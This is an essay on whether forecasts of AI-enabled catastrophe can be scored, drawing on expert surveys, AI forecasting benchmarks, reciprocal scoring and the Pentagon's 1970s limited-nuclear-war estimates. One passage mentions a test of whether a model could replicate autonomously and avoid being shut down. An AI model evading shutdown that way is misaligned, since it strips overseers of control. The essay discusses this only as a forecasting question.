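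The gap between LEAP and the Delphi study is harder to explain by thresholds. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of 1 million deaths. If the thresholds were otherwise the same, the Delphi figure should have been lower than LEAP's.

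Some of that gap comes from the Delphi study's use of means and its inclusion of social harm, and some may come from experts adding up losses from many events. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated the risks in their own field. They attribute the much lower figures in the 2022 tournament to its threshold of 800 million deaths. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because a straight line between LEAP's two points for about 2030 gives roughly a 1.5% chance of a million deaths, still far below 21.5%.

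Estimates of the worst outcomes depend most on who is asked. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% among AI researchers, 10% among Kauk's language models and 25% among the AI safety leaders. The leaders' question included causes other than AI, which raises their figure. It also covered only the period to 2100, which lowers it, while the other question had no end date. Dangers other than AI would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference from the researchers. People who think the risk is high are more likely to choose a career in reducing it, so a survey of safety leaders was likely to produce a high figure. They may still be right, since they have also spent more time on the question than most researchers have.

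Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive also explain little of the disagreement among the leaders themselves. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so their timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in their estimates.

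## Whether estimates of AI-enabled catastrophe can be checked against outcomes

Suppose one analyst puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the two median estimates in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the lower estimate and 98.5% on the higher one, so it barely favours the lower. After n years without an epidemic, the evidence for the lower estimate is

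(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

Without an epidemic, this ratio takes about 190 years to reach ten to one. Even if the lower estimate is right, there is a 43% chance of an epidemic in that time, and a single epidemic would cancel the evidence from 133 years without one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for nearly two centuries, which few people would expect of a risk that depends on AI.

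Estimates of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity are even harder to tell apart. The table compares the LEAP experts' medians with AIRO's figures at launch.

| AI-caused catastrophe | LEAP experts | AIRO | Evidence for LEAP if none occurs | Evidence for AIRO if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 1.002 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% | 1.04 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% | 1.08 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

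Nobody would survive human extinction to score a forecast of it, so anyone who checks such a forecast will find that extinction has not happened, however large the risk was.

This also distorts forecasters' incentives. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee who must estimate the chance that her firm will go bankrupt but will be paid for accuracy only if it survives, so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. Lehmann thinks a reward that arrives after a global catastrophe would similarly fail to motivate experts forecasting it.

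The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how strong this effect can be. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is p, and cares only a fraction v as much about her score after a catastrophe as she otherwise would. She gets the best expected score by stating

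q = pv / (1 − p + pv)

If a forecaster believes the risk is 10% and v is 0.1, she should state 1.1%. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to check such estimates.

### High probabilities within five years

A forecast is easier to test when it gives a large chance to something happening soon. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming no new precautions. If each chance was exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance that none would cause a catastrophe is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. A sceptic who saw a 2% chance that any of them would do so would put that figure at 98%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic's forecast over the experts' by 6.5 to one, which is as much evidence as about 155 years without an epidemic in the earlier example.

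The test is much weaker if the risks are related, as Saeri and colleagues think likely. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI development goes badly, and that each risk has a 34% chance of occurring if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Each risk's overall chance is still 10%.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance that none occurs | Evidence for the sceptic if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
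| Independent | 15% | 6.5 to 1 |
| Partly driven by a common cause, as in the example | 52% | 1.9 to 1 |
| All occur together or not at all | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

Dependence makes the experts' claim harder to refute, but it does not lower the expected number of catastrophes, which is 1.8 in every row.

The study's broad definition of catastrophic harm, which includes financial and social damage as well as deaths, also makes its estimates harder to check. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold and that these harms may not be equally severe. Their categories also overlap, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

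Losses from cybercrime alone could pass $100 billion within five years. Anyone scoring a forecast of AI-enabled catastrophe would have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to AI, and whether separate frauds over five years count as one catastrophe.

The 10% figures apply only if governments and companies add no new precautions specific to AI. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If that counts as a new precaution, the forecasts arguably no longer apply.

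The study can still be tested because its experts also gave high probabilities of catastrophe for a world with cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, they put five risks at 11% or 12%, misalignment at 9%, competitive dynamics at 7%, and the remaining 17 at no less than 5%. If these risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 19%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the experts' estimates whether or not governments acted. The strength of that evidence would depend on how much the risks depend on one another and on whether someone defines what counts as a catastrophe before 2030.

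Saeri and colleagues find some support in the experts' broad agreement with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is too wide for the agreement to be much of a check. Lowering the chance of each of the 18 risks from 10% to 1% would raise the chance that none occurs from 15% to 83%.

### Smaller disasters

Researchers can also lower the threshold until events become common enough to count. The LEAP panel's smaller event is one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. These estimates imply a 31% chance by 2035. When the institute surveyed the panel in May and June 2026, it presented the question as unresolved.

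With a low threshold, the exact wording of the rules matters more because there will be many borderline cases. One arose from the institute's question about when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The suspension of access to Anthropic's models, days after the survey closed, closely resembled such a restriction, but the institute ruled that it did not qualify because the company had already released the models. Deaths will be harder to classify. Forecasters named military systems as one likely source, and if an army kills 50 people in a building that software had selected, lawyers and engineers may disagree for years about whether AI caused the deaths.

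Even a clear answer would be little help in estimating the chance of much larger disasters. A toll of 800 million deaths is 7.2 orders of magnitude larger than a toll of 50. If a disaster with 50 deaths has a 62% chance, one with 800 million has a 2% chance on the LEAP experts' figures, but only about a 0.01% chance if probability falls as quickly with size as it does for wars. A record of small accidents would fit both estimates equally well.

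It isn't clear whether a small AI disaster should raise or lower the estimated risk of a large one. It would show that AI can kill people on some scale, which should worry a sceptic. But forecasters who expect early disasters to prompt protective laws might slightly lower their estimates of the risk for 2050 after a disaster that killed 60 people.

### Testing the steps towards a catastrophe

An engineered epidemic requires someone who wants to cause it, the knowledge and skill to make the pathogen, and a pathogen that spreads. Forecasters can estimate each condition separately, and some of the conditions can be tested without harming anyone.

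One forecast in the biosecurity study could be checked within months. Most participants thought AI would not match top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those participants expected. Models had also probably passed a second milestone, on long written questions about biological threats.

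That result discredits their timing, but it doesn't show whether they were right that the milestone would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The fivefold rise also may not be their estimate of the ability's own effect on the risk. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this problem with mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more COVID-19 deaths if a government mandates them, because governments are more likely to do so when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, an expert who thought AI was a decade from matching virologists might treat an early success as a sign that AI was advancing faster in every dangerous respect. Her 1.5% would then include the risk from all those advances, not only from AI's skill at troubleshooting.

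Comparing the estimates with each other can expose inconsistencies. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, slightly below the 1.5% if AI did well on a written test. Yet thousands of amateurs able to make a live virus would seem far more dangerous than a model that answers questions well. The two medians come from separate questions and the sample was small, so the difference may be noise. Even so, the similar estimates suggest that the experts were responding more to a general worry about AI's skill in biology than to the particular ability described.

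Researchers can also test practical skill by randomly assigning novices to work with a language model or with ordinary reference material, then comparing how well each group performs harmless laboratory tasks. This measures practical help better than a written test does. A finding of little benefit would apply only to the models in the trial, and newer ones may appear before the researchers publish. Neither kind of test measures how many people want to start an epidemic, which may be the most uncertain step.

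Researchers have looked systematically for the most informative steps towards AI catastrophes in general. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 22 participants, some sceptical and some worried. One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could replicate autonomously and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between their forecasts, or about 5%. Closing the gap completely would take 19 such questions if their effects added up, but they probably would not, because a model that can copy itself is also more likely to pass other tests of dangerous ability.

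The small effect is partly to be expected, because people who had spent weeks discussing a dispute would already disagree less if an obvious test could settle it. The two groups also agreed on more than one would guess from their headline figures. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. By 2030 there will be evidence about which group better predicted the next few years of AI, but the researchers leave open how far that should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

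### Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over

An excellent record on questions that resolve quickly may be a reason to trust a forecaster on questions that don't, but in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had no clear link to their estimates of long-run risk. AIRO's case for trusting language models also depends on this inference from short-run accuracy, since the Forecasting Research Institute supports it by citing AI's performance on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test.

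ForecastBench draws its "dataset questions" from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and its "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

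A system that is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters may still be less accurate than they are. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure is 14%. These probabilities are too high to reject equal accuracy, but a somewhat less accurate system could easily produce the same results. Moreover, the systems named in July came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO's four models are from OpenAI and Anthropic.

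Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 forecasts and that doing so becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but its objection to using old forecasts as the baseline is sound.

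Another objection is that the systems may be copying other forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every entry with those prices. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none, human or machine, beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. No market offers a well-tested price for a catastrophe by 2100, so a model that relies on copying would have to copy published surveys instead.

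A forecaster's score on common events hardly depends on how well she judges rare ones. If the true probability of an event is p and she states q, her Brier score is on average (q − p)² worse than the best possible. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens the score by 0.01. Saying 1.5% when it is 0.3% worsens the score by only 0.000144, about 70 times less, although the estimate is five times too high. A system could therefore overestimate every rare risk fivefold and still rank first.

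Researchers could address this with a benchmark of only rare events that resolve soon, such as a coup in a particular country next month. If the true chance of each event was 0.3%, about 320 unrelated questions would on average give ten-to-one evidence for a forecaster who always said 0.3% over one who always said 1.5%. The benchmark would show whether a system handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether it understands a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

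Testing models on past events would be quicker than waiting for new ones, but their training data may already contain the answers. A model trained on text from 2021 cannot give a genuine forecast of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the training data stop before an event, the model's search tool may return a page that someone edited afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results.

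That share is small, but so was the lead. A system as good as the superforecasters would reach 0.108 if it had the answers to 2.7% of the questions. Since a system may read many search results for each question, leaks could have affected at least that share. The developers also tested their system on 64 questions whose answers were still unknown, but these were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. ForecastBench's main leaderboard largely avoids leaks by collecting forecasts before the answers are known, which is practical only because its questions resolve within weeks or months.

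### Scoring forecasts by agreement

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They recommend dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and scoring each forecaster by how closely she predicts the other team's median. If she expects the other team to be careful and well informed, she should do best by working out the most likely truth. The method also gives her a score in days instead of decades.

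Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions with known outcomes. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups, which made ten forecasts each. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the third no reward for either. The group that predicted superforecasters was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both were more accurate than the third. According to Lehmann, the group that predicted superforecasters also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the group paid for accuracy.

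This is good evidence that the method can make people try harder, but Lehmann notes that the experiment differs from the proposal. Participants in the experiment predicted superforecasters' forecasts, and the superforecasters were scored against real outcomes. People who expect superforecasters to know better than they do have a strong reason to look for the truth. In a tournament about extinction, the two teams predict each other's forecasts, and neither is scored against what happens.

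In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their median estimates were similar. Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting policy rankings look good in hindsight. Lehmann is less convinced, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt. He thinks the study demonstrates how to use the method but does not test its accuracy.

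Karger and colleagues use a question about pandemic deaths over the next century to show how the method could go wrong. Three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, since anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that one forecaster always does the serious work and all expect careful work to lead to the same number. The second condition does not hold for AI catastrophe, because experts on AI who work hard still reach very different numbers.

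Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an obscure but important article would score better by ignoring it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If each has only a 2% chance, the chance that all miss it rises to 36%. It could be higher still if they all read the same websites, because their chances of finding the article would no longer be independent.

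Evidence on related methods is mixed. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and others in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as scoring them against outcomes. He also describes an experiment by Gao and others that tested a different kind of peer scoring. Players soon learned to agree on false answers that paid better, and players on a fixed wage were more honest. The game was very simple and repeated many times, which made collusion easier than it would be among forecasters who answer once.

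Scores based on agreement also cannot reveal an error that most people share, such as the 2022 participants' underestimate of AI progress. In their proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that these scores are imperfect and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that researchers can measure. They therefore suggest asking for both a forecast and a prediction of other people's forecasts on every question, so that researchers can compare the two whenever an outcome becomes known.

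### The deaths expected from a limited nuclear war

The closest precedent for checking estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened comes from the Cold War. In March 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack limited to American military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. He wanted the United States to be able to fight such a limited war. Several senators doubted that an attack large enough to matter could kill so few people, and Senator Clifford Case asked for the calculations.

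According to *Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976), Schlesinger returned in September with a computer estimate of about 800,000 deaths. It assumed that the Soviet Union would aim a single one-megaton warhead at each of 1,054 missile silos, and that Americans would have extensive shelters and use them. The Senate then had Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) review the figures. In February 1975, the OTA's expert panel, which included Drell, reported that the figures were "substantially too low".

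The panel reached this conclusion without a war to compare the Pentagon's estimates with. It found that the Pentagon had paid too little attention to deaths in the months and years after the explosions. The panel's list of effects to examine, which OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reprints, includes cancers and the disruption of transport and medical care. The panel also found that the imagined attack was not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, so the Pentagon had calculated the deaths from an attack that a real enemy would have had little reason to make.

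Analysts could also vary the assumptions to see which ones mattered:

- Exploding the warheads at ground level instead of in the air could quadruple deaths from fallout, because the blasts would throw up more radioactive soil.
- In one postulated attack, typical March winds led to three times as many casualties as typical June winds, because they carried the fallout over different places.
- A one-megaton warhead on a naval shipyard or another target near a city would kill 50,000 to 100,000 people by blast alone. Between eight and 16 such warheads would therefore kill as many people as the Pentagon expected from all 1,054 aimed at silos.

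Drell and von Hippel concluded that an attack with few casualties would be militarily insignificant, while one that seriously damaged American forces would kill a very large number of civilians. Von Hippel had helped prepare an independent analysis for the Senate, so neither author was a neutral observer, but their main point depends on the Pentagon's calculations as well as their own. OTA's later and fuller study put possible deaths from a major attack on military targets at up to 20 million, 25 times the Pentagon's 800,000. Some of that increase comes from assuming different attacks and less shelter, not from correcting mistakes.

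Outsiders could examine estimates of AI catastrophe in the same way, by asking which assumptions change the answer most and whether a low figure describes the attack that a capable enemy would choose. But the panel had the advantage that the physics of nuclear explosions was well established and the United States had measured fallout from its tests over hundreds of miles. Nobody has comparable measurements of what a highly capable AI would do. The panel also had to estimate only the deaths if an attack occurred. It did not say how likely an attack was, and it could not have learned this by studying wind and fallout.

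### Whether unscored probabilities should guide policy

Those who want governments to use such estimates argue that waiting for a track record means waiting until it is too late. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues criticise "traditionalists" for restricting forecasting to questions with objective answers, which excludes many of the questions that policymakers most need answered. They also argue that even if long-range forecasts soon become no better than chance, forecasters could still be useful by updating quickly and guiding small policy adjustments over one to five years. They say the expected number of lives saved would be "massive" even if the gains in information were modest.

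This last argument is partly circular. A small improvement saves many lives in expectation only if the risk is large enough, and nobody has been able to score estimates of that risk against outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and probably require action, and they conclude that current efforts are inadequate. Yet they also say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. An average of opinions about loosely defined harms is a reason to investigate, but it is a poor basis for a legal requirement. Frameworks for dams or chemical plants can use a strict threshold because engineers have records of failures.

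Lehmann reviews methods for rewarding forecasts that nobody can verify and concludes that science, business and government should not adopt them yet, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Most are so complicated that participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay. He also warns against simply telling people that honesty will earn them the most. Telling them this makes their answers more accurate, but it may not be true, and participants who find out that it's false may stop believing what researchers tell them.

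His conclusion is about the methods, so a government could accept it and still ask experts for their opinions in the ordinary way. The nuclear case is a stronger warning about doing that. Schlesinger used the estimate of 800,000 deaths to argue that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks by assuming "massive civilian fatalities", and so an unscored number made a dangerous policy look more reasonable. Even so, the senators responded by seeking more estimates rather than banning them. They had other experts examine the assumptions and produce their own numbers, which could not be scored either.

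The accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. In the biosecurity study, the median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA and RNA orders would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. At AIRO's rate of $220 billion for 100,000 deaths, that reduction would be worth at least $1.9 billion a year. If the experts had overstated the effect tenfold, it would still be worth $190 million a year. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year would therefore be justified in both cases, but safeguards that cost $1 billion a year would be justified only if the experts were roughly correct.

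Halting the development of advanced AI would mean giving up far more, so the case for it depends much more heavily on the probability of the very worst outcomes. A government that distrusts every estimate of that probability still has to choose. Continuing as before makes sense only if it believes the risk is small enough to accept, a belief as untested as the experts' estimates.
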